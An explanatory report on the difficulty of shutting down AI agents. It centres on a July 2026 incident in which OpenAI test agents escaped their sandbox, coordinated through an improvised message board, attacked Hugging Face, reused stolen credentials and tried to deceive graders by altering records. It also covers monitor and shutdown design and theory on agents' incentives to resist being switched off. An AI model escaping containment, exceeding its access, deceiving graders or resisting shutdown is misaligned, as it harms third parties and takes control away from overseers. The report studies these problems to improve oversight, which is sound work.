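# Whether AI agents can be reliably shut down, and what testing would show it

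## What it takes to stop an AI agent

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that turn its output into actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. The model is usually a large language model, a system that learned to produce text from a large amount of existing text. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces bad text when it goes wrong, an agent can keep acting until something stops it. In July 2026, agents under test at the AI company OpenAI broke out of their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Members of the US Congress have since proposed "kill switch" bills.

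Stopping an AI agent means ending its activity and any other activity it has started. This is harder than switching off a machine because an agent is made up of multiple parts, often running on computers owned by different companies, and stopping one part can leave the others running.

### The parts of an agent

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on a rented cloud server to repair failing tests in its billing software overnight. The agent's model is a very large set of stored numbers, called weights, on the servers of the AI company that made it. The harness, an ordinary program on the rented server, sends the model the task and the history so far, receives a reply (say, a request to run a command), runs the command and sends back the result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this cycle as gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome.

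The agent also has tools, in this case a command line, the code repository and the team's chat channel. Its credentials are the keys and passwords that give it access to those systems. The harness runs on an ordinary server, and the model runs on specialised chips. The agent also has stored memory, perhaps a file of notes and a list of unfinished jobs for a later session to pick up.

The model does not act on the billing software directly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, illustrates this with email. The model only produces a text request to send a message, and a program with access to the account sends it. That program, the harness, is conventional software, so conventional measures can stop it whatever the model produces.

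Perez lists six sites at which someone could halt such a system, from the model down to the electricity supply, and finds that a halt at any one of them is partial. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, writing as a software engineer at the Australian research agency CSIRO, adds permissions and saved instructions to what a stop has to cover. For the coding agent, the possibilities look like this:

| What someone ends | What stops | What may carry on | Who usually controls it |
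|---|---|---|---|
| The model's replies to this agent | New output from that model | Commands already issued; the harness, which can retry or call another model | The model's provider |
| The harness | The cycle of requests and actions | Programs it launched, scheduled jobs, work handed to other agents | The company using the agent, or its cloud operator |
| One tool | That route to other systems | The agent, which may find another route | The company using the agent |
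| A credential | Access to whatever the credential opens | The agent itself, and its access through other credentials | Whoever issued the credential |
| Computing power | Everything on that equipment | Parts and copies on other equipment; a sudden power cut may also destroy logs | The cloud operator, data centre or electricity company |
| Stored memory | What a later session could resume | The session now running | The company using the agent |

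Nothing in the table can undo a message already sent or a payment already made. Ending the agent can even trigger a new task. Lu describes a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The operator then has to know about the task and disable it before ending the agent.

### Why "kill switch" misleads

Perez objects to the phrase because it makes stopping sound purely technical and suggests that a single act turns a machine off. How misleading it is depends on the system's scale. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping a system in one building or data centre could be "trivially easy", by pulling the plug or blocking internet access. The coding agent is close to that case, since the company knows which server the harness runs on. A large AI service is harder to stop because it runs across many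 data centres around the world, as The Indian Express (2026) points out, and those centres have backup systems designed to keep work going through an outage.

Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, argues in the USA Today article that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee stopping an agent. He says that if one provider cuts off an agent, the harness can switch to another provider's model. The harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can sit anywhere on the internet, often across several computers.

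That goes too far for most agents. A thirty-line harness still needs either an account with a provider, which the provider can close, or its own weights and chips. But Nguyen is right that the maker of one model cannot by itself promise to stop an agent that uses it. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, reaches a more modest conclusion in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. He thinks a universal switch is nearly impossible today, and advises firms to control their own agents and keep other people's agents out.

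### Disabling, isolating and asking

The local controls can disable an agent or isolate it. A disable control ends the agent's activity, for example by killing the harness process or refusing it access to the model. An isolation control cuts the agent off from networks, data or other systems, whether or not it keeps running. Revoking a credential can do either. Revoking the key that lets the harness call the model disables the coding agent, because it then has no further model output to act on, while revoking its key to the code repository isolates it from the repository but lets it carry on with whatever it can still reach.

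Some products combine the two. Nvidia's OpenShell runs agents inside sandboxes, which are walled-off computing environments. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), restarting a sandbox produces new credentials and invalidates the old ones, while deleting it prevents a frozen agent from resuming. Nvidia also has a hardware design, Sentry, that monitors agents from outside the machine they run on. By Nvidia's own account, Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary, but this does not stop an agent from doing damage inside the boundary.

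It also matters whether the control needs the model's cooperation. A stop request, such as typing "stop" into a chat window, is text that the model reads and can obey or ignore. An external stop, such as killing the process, acts through other software, hardware or people, so it works even if the model ignores requests. Requests do have advantages, since an agent that complies can finish writing a file and report what it has left undone. Perez, however, treats even a firmly worded instruction as one more thing for the model to weigh, and argues that a stop has to rest on controls the agent cannot alter or get round.

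### The steps of a successful stop

Suppose that at two in the morning the coding agent, unable to repair a test, starts deleting the billing records that make it fail. Someone or something has to detect this, such as an engineer or an alarm on database deletions. Then a person with authority has to order the stop, unless a rule agreed in advance triggers it automatically. Finally, the order has to reach the right server or the model's input.

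After that, every running copy has to end. A running copy is one process running a model, so a coding agent with three helpers counts as four copies, even if they all share the same weights. Somebody then has to check for live processes, because a lack of output is weak evidence that the copies have ended. Nothing can be allowed to restart them either, including scheduled jobs and supervisor programs that automatically restart processes.

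Lu offers a fairly detailed design for the later steps. The system keeps a record of all the work the agent starts or delegates, stored out of the agent's reach. When a stopping condition arises, a shutdown controller uses the record to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. An independent verifier then checks for anything that could continue or restart. If the danger is immediate, the system carries out the stop first and checks afterward. An incomplete record makes it hard to stop only the affected work, so unrelated tasks may be stopped too.

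Lu proposes this architecture for environments in which companies test agents, but reports no trial of how often it succeeds. A company's live systems are a harder setting because they may keep no such record.

All six steps must work to stop an agent, so the whole process is less reliable than the individual steps. If each step worked 95 times in 100, independently of the others, all six would work about 74 times in 100 (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). If each worked 99 times in 100, all six would work about 94 times in 100. Real steps are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, showing that a kill command terminates a process is weak evidence that all six steps will work.

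### What greater independence changes

These steps get harder to carry out as agents work longer without supervision. One measure of that is running time. Anthropic measured this in its coding agent, Claude Code, by turn, meaning the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and handing back control. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, but the longest turns were growing fast. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. These figures predate the current models.

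The other measure is how long the same work would take a person. The evaluation nonprofit METR reports a "50% time horizon", which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as how long people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. It measures difficulty, and the agent itself may need far less time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that results are weaker on tasks that call for judgment.

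Results from actual workplaces are less dramatic. OpenAI says its agents completed 46% of research assignments worth two to four hours of human work without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. For assignments of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes company data of this kind as proof that the benchmark charts badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He may well be right about the forecasts, but that matters less for stopping agents, because an agent that needs help with about two in three long assignments still acts unattended until somebody notices.

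An operator also can't rely on telling an agent when to finish. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) added one instruction to each task, asking the agent to work for a set period of between about a minute and several days. Anthropic's model Fable 5.1, in Claude Code, typically missed the requested time by a factor of 2.9, which would turn an hour into about 20 minutes or nearly three hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in the company's Codex harness, missed by a factor of only 1.2. A time limit in the instructions is a stop request made in advance. An operator can instead set the limit outside the agent with a credential that expires, which Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommended to IT Brew so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity".

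When an agent runs for longer, people take longer to notice a problem and more unfinished work accumulates. Faster action can make a human order to stop useless. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off a portfolio before its owner can read the confirmations. When many copies cooperate, the hard part becomes finding them all, and about 1,200 agents were at work in the July 2026 incident. Wider access means more credentials to revoke and more companies to call. Lasting effects limit what anyone can confirm, since another organisation's system may stay altered after every process has stopped.

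An agent that can act on its own controls poses a different sort of problem, because it can affect every step of a shutdown. A train resists its brakes only through momentum, as Perez puts it, whereas a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and work against it. Such an agent might interfere with the evidence of trouble, the delivery of the order to stop, or the check afterwards. Lu therefore places the records and the shutdown controls where the agent cannot modify them.

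### Two opposite failures

A stop can fail to happen when it is needed, or happen when it isn't. Perez illustrates both failures with the emergency button on an escalator. On 27 February 2026 Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button needlessly can throw riders off their feet. For a time, Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator buttons because it feared pranksters. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

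Agents can also stop when they shouldn't. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges on the orders of a stranger posing as its owner. A test that counted only obedience would have scored this as a success. *ShutdownMod* (2026) addresses the problem with a harness that lets the agent verify a signature on a stop request before deciding whether to halt. A signature can show that the order came from an authorised operator, but not that the order is sensible, and each added check can block or delay a genuine order.

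The two errors also harm different people. A company that shuts down a data centre to end one agent halts everything else running there and faces angry customers the same day. Vermeer told USA Today that it might never be rational for the people in charge of the switch to use it unless they are liable for not using it.

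## Noticing trouble, ordering the stop and finding every copy

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. Staff saw signs of trouble in May, traced an alarm to the right test in June and repaired a compromised server in early July. They began stopping the test only on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and took another ten days to find and shut down the last known copy of the main model behind the attack.

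OpenAI gave these dates in a technical report on 26 August. The report is the company's own account, although the security firm CrowdStrike helped check the key findings. OpenAI was still reviewing how its staff had handled the early signs.

### Warnings before the attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure what the models could do without them. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model did most of the damage.

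OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but the agents exploited flaws in a shared internal service for downloading software and used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. They also used exposed credentials and further flaws to break into other systems.

The first signs came during training, weeks before the attack. On 12 May an agent left a note on the shared service asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the service, and around then an internal team noticed the agents' messages and some forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled the response in early July did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

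The next alarm did reach people who could act on it. On 27 June a security tool detected an agent probing machines on the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The hacking may not have looked alarming because this was a test of hacking. No customers depended on the internal test, though, so pausing it would have caused little disruption. Detection had worked, but nobody took the next step of ordering a stop.

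By then the agents had held administrator access to the shared service for a day, and they kept it for another week. They overloaded the service late on 4 July, and it crashed. Responders investigating the crash found the compromise, took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt version on 6 July. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

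The responders had treated the incident as a server compromise. They fixed the flaws they knew about and rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board. But the research model had been trained while the old board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents. Rebuilding the server could not remove this tendency, because it was stored in the model's weights. It probably made the agents readier to create another channel, which they did on 8 July.

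### Hugging Face ends the intrusion

On Saturday 11 July an agent first ran its own commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. Agents gained administrator access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack, according to an investigation by METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research that Perez cites.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were or which model they used. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company noticed the attack through a system that uses a language model to sort security signals from everyday noise. Its staff closed the flaws, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. They have since changed their alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

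This cut the agents off from Hugging Face's systems, but they kept running on OpenAI's computers. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned to OpenAI's internal network and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked machines. On 17 July, OpenAI still did not know that it had any part in the attack, and it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

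### From the alarm to the order

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm about unusual use of credentials linked to the shared service. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool, took control of an underlying server and created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the stop began, agents solved the exercise they were being tested on.

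Part of the difficulty was that the alarm only flagged a set of credentials, so responders had to work out which of the company's many workloads (jobs running on its computers) was using them. They connected the alarm with ExploitGym only later.

The connection with Hugging Face emerged the next day. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, includes this exchange in a timeline based on a conference talk by OpenAI. The exchange shows how much OpenAI's understanding of the incident depended on evidence held by the victim.

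### Finding every copy

The shutdown then proceeded in stages:

| Date | What OpenAI ended or removed | What was still there |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July | Active ExploitGym runs, from 17:37 UTC | Accounts and programs the agents had created; the ability to launch new runs |
| 20 July | Six groups of programs and 22 administrator accounts that agents had created; 311 storage areas used for messages; all new ExploitGym launches | Other workloads using the same family of models |
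| 23 July | All workloads of the research model's family, according to reports at the time; OpenAI also locked down the weights | At least one checkpoint |
| 25 July | All training and inference for the research model and models derived from it | The same checkpoint |
| 29 July | That checkpoint | No further copy that OpenAI has reported |

OpenAI does not explain why there was still training and inference (running a trained model to produce output) to stop on 25 July if every workload in the family had shut down by 23 July. The later order may have covered derived models missing from the first list, or it may have banned starting anything new.

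The discovery on 29 July is easier to interpret. A checkpoint is one saved version of a model's weights, and a single training run can produce many. OpenAI describes this one as "low-traffic" and reports no harm from it, but it was found six days after the company had reports that the whole model family was shut down.

An operator who looks for suspicious traffic may miss a rarely used copy because it produces so little activity. The operator needs an inventory that records where each checkpoint is stored, which processes have loaded it, who can start it and which other models derive from it. Somebody has to compare the inventory with what is running, because a list compiled from memory during an emergency will probably omit the same things that people forgot to stop.

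The independent verifier in Lu's design would make that comparison. To prevent a restart, OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began changing the keys that protect them.

Finding and ending every copy of the first model on 13 July would not have removed the material its agents had left in readable storage. On 19 July, in a separate test run, agents using a different unreleased model found that material and used it to regain administrator access. They could also issue themselves new credentials, so revoking the old ones would not have kept them out.

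The agents had also stored files and credentials in an account at a third company, which OpenAI had to preserve as evidence and then remove. A shutdown inventory therefore has to include accounts, keys, stored files and changes to other systems, as well as processes and weights.

### What a delay costs

A rough way to measure the cost of delay is to count what agents can do before a stop takes effect:

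actions before the stop = actions per minute × minutes until the stop takes effect

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the attackers took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to an extract from its technical timeline in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of about 2.7 actions a minute over four and a half days. At that rate, the attackers would take about 80 more actions during a 30-minute review.

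The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* range from 1,130 actions on 13 July to 7,677 on 11 July. On the busiest day the agents averaged about 5.3 actions a minute. At that rate, they would take about 160 in half an hour.

These figures describe a large group of agents and include only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. They also give every action equal weight, although one successful credential theft can matter more than a thousand failed attempts. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions "went nowhere", but the agents tried so many that they found a route that worked. The calculation is still useful for comparing delays, as long as it covers the whole time needed to notice the trouble, decide what to do and carry out the stop.

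On 19 July, 334 minutes passed between the alarm and the first stops. At the average rate from the earlier attack, that would have been enough time for about 900 actions, though the rate that day may have been quite different. The longest delay was the 22 days between the alarm of 27 June and the first stops on 19 July.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's new procedure is meant to prevent a repeat of the decision of 27 June. It relies on monitors that check a model's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons about a task. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. The most serious alerts page responders at any hour. If the responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

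The new rule makes uncertainty a reason to pause, whereas in June the test continued because nobody thought a stop was necessary. An 1898 railway rule book that Perez quotes applied a similar principle. A driver who ran over a small explosive warning charge had to stop, then proceed cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger.

The two half-hours can add up to an hour before anyone orders a pause. In that time, agents could take about 160 actions at the average rate of the July attack, or 320 at the rate on its busiest day. Carrying out the order takes more time. A pause after an hour would still have helped in July, when the agents needed most of 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's servers. It would be too late if agents could do serious damage within minutes.

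However, the new rule's wording could still allow staff to decide against a stop by calling real activity a "false positive" because it seemed harmless. The responders in June confirmed that the activity was real but judged that it did not require a stop. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that require escalation, such as unauthorised coordination between agents, which should leave less room for that judgment. It is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The power to approve restarts also mattered in July, since the tests resumed on 7 July before the company understood what the agents had been doing.

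To follow the rule, responders must also know what to pause. An alert from a monitor attached to a particular run immediately shows which run to pause, but the security alarm of 19 July did not. OpenAI is building tools that would let staff halt test workloads across the company by type of workload, agent or test. These would be particularly helpful when the source is uncertain, because staff could pause a whole category while they investigate.

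OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its monitors at the time did not cover ExploitGym, so extending them is an improvement. But OpenAI made this estimate after tuning the monitors to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so it is a poor guide to how they would handle new kinds. A page also does not stop an agent by itself, as the June alarm showed.

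Reading a model's chain of thought does not always reveal its real goals, as research by Anthropic and others has shown (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI told reporters that the company designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. In July, some of the models tried to deceive the automated graders by erasing or altering their records, but they described these plans explicitly there, and OpenAI found no attempt that changed the logs its monitors see.

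The incident also suggests that operators could watch long runs on apparently impossible tasks more closely, or end them early. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that spent longer reasoning were also more likely to find the board and join in.

### Missed alarms and needless stops

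Whether to pause a run on an uncertain alarm depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose a needless pause costs $1,000 and leaving a dangerous run alone costs $1 million, all of which a pause would prevent. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds about 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but pausing will usually be the better choice for an internal test, because the test can resume later.

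The difficulty is the number of false alarms. Suppose that monitors watch 100,000 runs a day, of which five are dangerous. Even if they catch all five and wrongly flag only one in a thousand of the rest, they will produce about 100 false alarms a day. Around 95% of alerts would be false, and reviewing the false ones at 30 minutes each would take 50 hours of staff time a day. People who see that many false alarms may begin to dismiss alerts. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for its monitors, so it is hard to tell whether responders can keep to the rule.

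Automatic shutdown would remove the wait for a human decision. In August, OpenAI said it was working on a system that would end tests if the people it paged did not respond within a short time, and that its eventual goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". But every false alarm that triggered such a system would cause a needless stop, because nobody would catch the mistake first.

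Hugging Face was needlessly blocked in a similar way while investigating the attack. Its staff tried to analyse the attackers' logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' automatic safeguards blocked the material because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to running GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. An automatic shutdown that cannot distinguish defenders from attackers could disable the agents a company is using to respond to an attack.

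Longer stops cost much more than a half-hour pause. After the incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, which it says caused significant cost and delay. It would be sensible to let software make short, reversible pauses on weaker evidence and leave longer stops to people. OpenAI's plan for "tiered responses" appears similar, though its accounts of the incident don't include the thresholds.

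### How often anyone stops a harmful system

In June OpenAI could have stopped the test but did not. Perez has tried to find out how often this happens, using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. The May 2026 version he used contains 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his questions and studied the other 1,400.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified every incident without access to each other's answers. They classified whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez settled some disagreements himself and used rules for the others. He registered those rules before applying them to the whole set, but after looking at the disagreements in a preview of 200 incidents.

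AI was central in 1,213 incidents, and in 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Institutions stopped most of the other 241. Companies or other private bodies withdrew a system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. A real-time technical cutoff, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped only 32.

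The 80% is not the failure rate of shutdown controls. The database collects reported harms, so it is unlikely to include cases where an operator stopped a system before it did damage. Perez also does not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop. A fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry, therefore counts as an incident without a stop, although it was over almost as soon as it began.

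Perez found that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. The decision of 27 June would belong in this group had it occurred before he collected his data. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but he judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 and technical capacity in 126.

For agentic systems the result was reversed, with authority missing in only five cases and technical capacity in 30. Perez's category includes any system that pursues a goal over several steps with little supervision. Of the 30 technical gaps, 15 involved vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. Six cases are weak evidence about the agents that companies now run, so the result gives little support for investing in better controls for them. The breakdown was also exploratory, since Perez had not planned it in advance.

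The larger finding about missing authority depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez instructed the models to treat harms from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as legal gaps. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those 249 were counted as technical gaps instead, there would be 375 technical gaps and 257 legal ones. When Perez reversed only the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, the legal share fell from 80% to between 68% and 77%. He acknowledges that a reader who doubts that platforms can reliably screen such content would classify many of these cases as technical.

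The models also disagreed fairly often. They gave the same answer in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central, 80% on what stopped the system and 60% on whether a stop was possible. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 on the three questions.

The models were also sometimes wrong when they agreed. Perez checked 24 incidents on which they agreed, chosen mainly from the harder cases, and changed the classifications of five. The 80% figure is more reliable than the explanations for it. Among the 677 incidents that both models classified identically without any correction, 82.6% had no stop.

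More autonomous systems were stopped somewhat more often (32% of agentic systems, compared with 18% of non-agentic ones), although the models' ratings of autonomy were their least reliable. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved what Perez classifies as resistance to being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it in San Francisco. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting political claims into unrelated answers after its operators' first attempt to correct it.

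## Whether an agent can be designed to accept being shut down

Resistance was very rare in the incidents that Perez studied, but theorists have long expected capable agents to resist being stopped. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent will usually fail at its task if someone switches it off before it finishes, so avoiding shutdown helps with the task even if the agent has no survival instinct.

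Researchers have tried to remove an agent's incentive to resist shutdown by making it uncertain about what people want, by keeping interruptions from distorting what it learns, by training it to have no preference about how long it runs, and by ranking obedience to a stop order above every other goal. Each approach is supported by a proof or an experiment in a simplified setting, but none yet removes the need for an external way to stop the agent.

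### Why almost any goal can favour staying on

Some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so agents with very different final goals are likely to pursue them. Philosophers call this argument instrumental convergence. Suppose the coding agent's only goal is to make every test pass. It doesn't value its own survival, but if an engineer ends its process before it finishes, the tests will keep failing. If the agent can prevent the shutdown, and nothing in its goal counts against doing so, preventing it makes the tests more likely to pass.

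The argument assumes that the agent chooses whatever best achieves its goals, which may not describe a language model well. Neth (2025) notes in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that nothing in the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, obviously corresponds to a rule for choosing this way.

The argument also depends on an assumption about the agent's other goals. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for its operator's wishes. Staying on might help with the tests but conflict with those wishes. Nobody can conclude that the agent will resist without knowing its goals and how much weight each has.

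Thorstad also objects to the claim that AI threatens humanity's survival. To support that claim, the argument would have to show that agents resist shutdown even when continuing would cause a catastrophe, but a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals an agent might have. This objection offers little reassurance to a company whose agent is deleting billing records, because deleting them does not hinder the agent's goal of passing tests.

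Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) gave a formal reason, which Thorstad explains, to doubt that training will give an agent the right goals. They assume that the agent learns a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that produces the right behaviour in every situation it met in training, and that all the functions that do this are equally likely. If one of these functions favours shutting down in some new situation, swapping its score for shutdown with its score for a state the agent could keep returning to gives another function that fits the training equally well. This second function favours staying on if the agent gives enough weight to the future. If there are many such states, only a small minority of the functions favour shutdown.

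Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. He is right that trained models generalise better than the theorem assumes, but how well they generalise to stop orders needs to be tested.

### The off-switch game

An agent that is certain of its goal can only lose by letting someone interfere, so one remedy is to make it less certain. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot that aims to do what the human values but does not know exactly what that is.

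The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

Suppose the robot believes that an action has a 95% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 5% chance of being worth −10. Its choices then look like this:

| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
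|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 | 9.0 |
| Defers to a human who never errs | 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 | 9.5 |
| Defers to a human who errs 20% of the time | 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 10 | 7.5 |
| Switches itself off | – | 0 |

Deferring to the faultless human is worth 0.5 more than acting, because she blocks the action in the 5% of cases where it would do harm. Her decision to switch the robot off is evidence that the action was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who always chooses correctly, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be good or bad. This holds however confident the robot is, although the gain shrinks as its confidence grows.

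The human who errs 20% of the time blocks many good actions and lets some bad ones through, so the robot now expects to gain 1.5 by overriding her, even though its only aim is to serve her. If her error rate is *e*, deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*. This exceeds the 9.0 from overriding her only when *e* is below 5%, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. Whenever the possible benefit and harm are equal in size, the robot defers only to a human who errs less often than it does, so a more accurate agent has less reason to accept being stopped.

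Higher stakes can reverse the result. If the bad outcome were worth −100 instead of −10, acting at once would be worth 4.5, and deferring to the same error-prone human would be worth 6.6. The robot would then defer, because the possible loss is large enough to make even an unreliable check worthwhile.

Real people don't make mistakes at a fixed rate, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. They assume that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is then:

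incentive to defer = σ² × (how strongly the human's choice responds to the action's value) − |μ| × (chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The first term is the value of what the human knows, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's choices carry little information, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch. This reasoning is risky because an agent could apply it to any operator it considers unreliable. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of robot beliefs and human error.

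### What the game does not prove

The game shows that an agent has good reason to accept being shut down if it aims to serve the human, is unsure how, and believes her decisions are reliable enough. It does not show that any trained model has those aims or beliefs. A designer also cannot simply make an agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent with exaggerated uncertainty produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

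They also model a single decision in which the human is the only source of information about what she wants. An agent that could find this out some other way might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

Neth shows that an agent may do better not to ask even a human with perfect judgment, because her answer can be garbled on its way to the agent. In his example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is somewhere between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5. If Rob mistook "yes" for "no", or the reverse, slightly more than once in 100 times, asking would no longer be the better choice.

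The game's result also depends on the agent making decisions in a particular way. Neth argues that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can have good reason to refuse information, because the information might be misleading. So can an agent that is not certain it will revise its beliefs correctly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyses how an agent's reasons to accept or avoid shutdown change when the agent and the human have different information.

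Companies' training methods may make people look less reliable than they are. Companies often ask people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that the two can't be compared. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that a person forced to choose may answer differently on different days, and so appear to make mistakes. In their version of the game, a robot that is certain of such a person's preferences always evades her supervision. They would let people decline to rank the answers.

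### How interruptions can bias learning

The off-switch game concerns an agent that already has its beliefs. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward, and being interrupted while it learns can teach it to avoid interruption. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a human shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. In a worse case, an agent might learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

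An agent is safely interruptible, in their sense, if interruptions do not change what it eventually learns to do. It should come to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods that keep a running estimate of the future reward each action will bring. After each step, they adjust the estimate towards a target:

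Q-learning's target = reward now + γ × estimated value of the best next action

Sarsa's target = reward now + γ × estimated value of the next action actually taken

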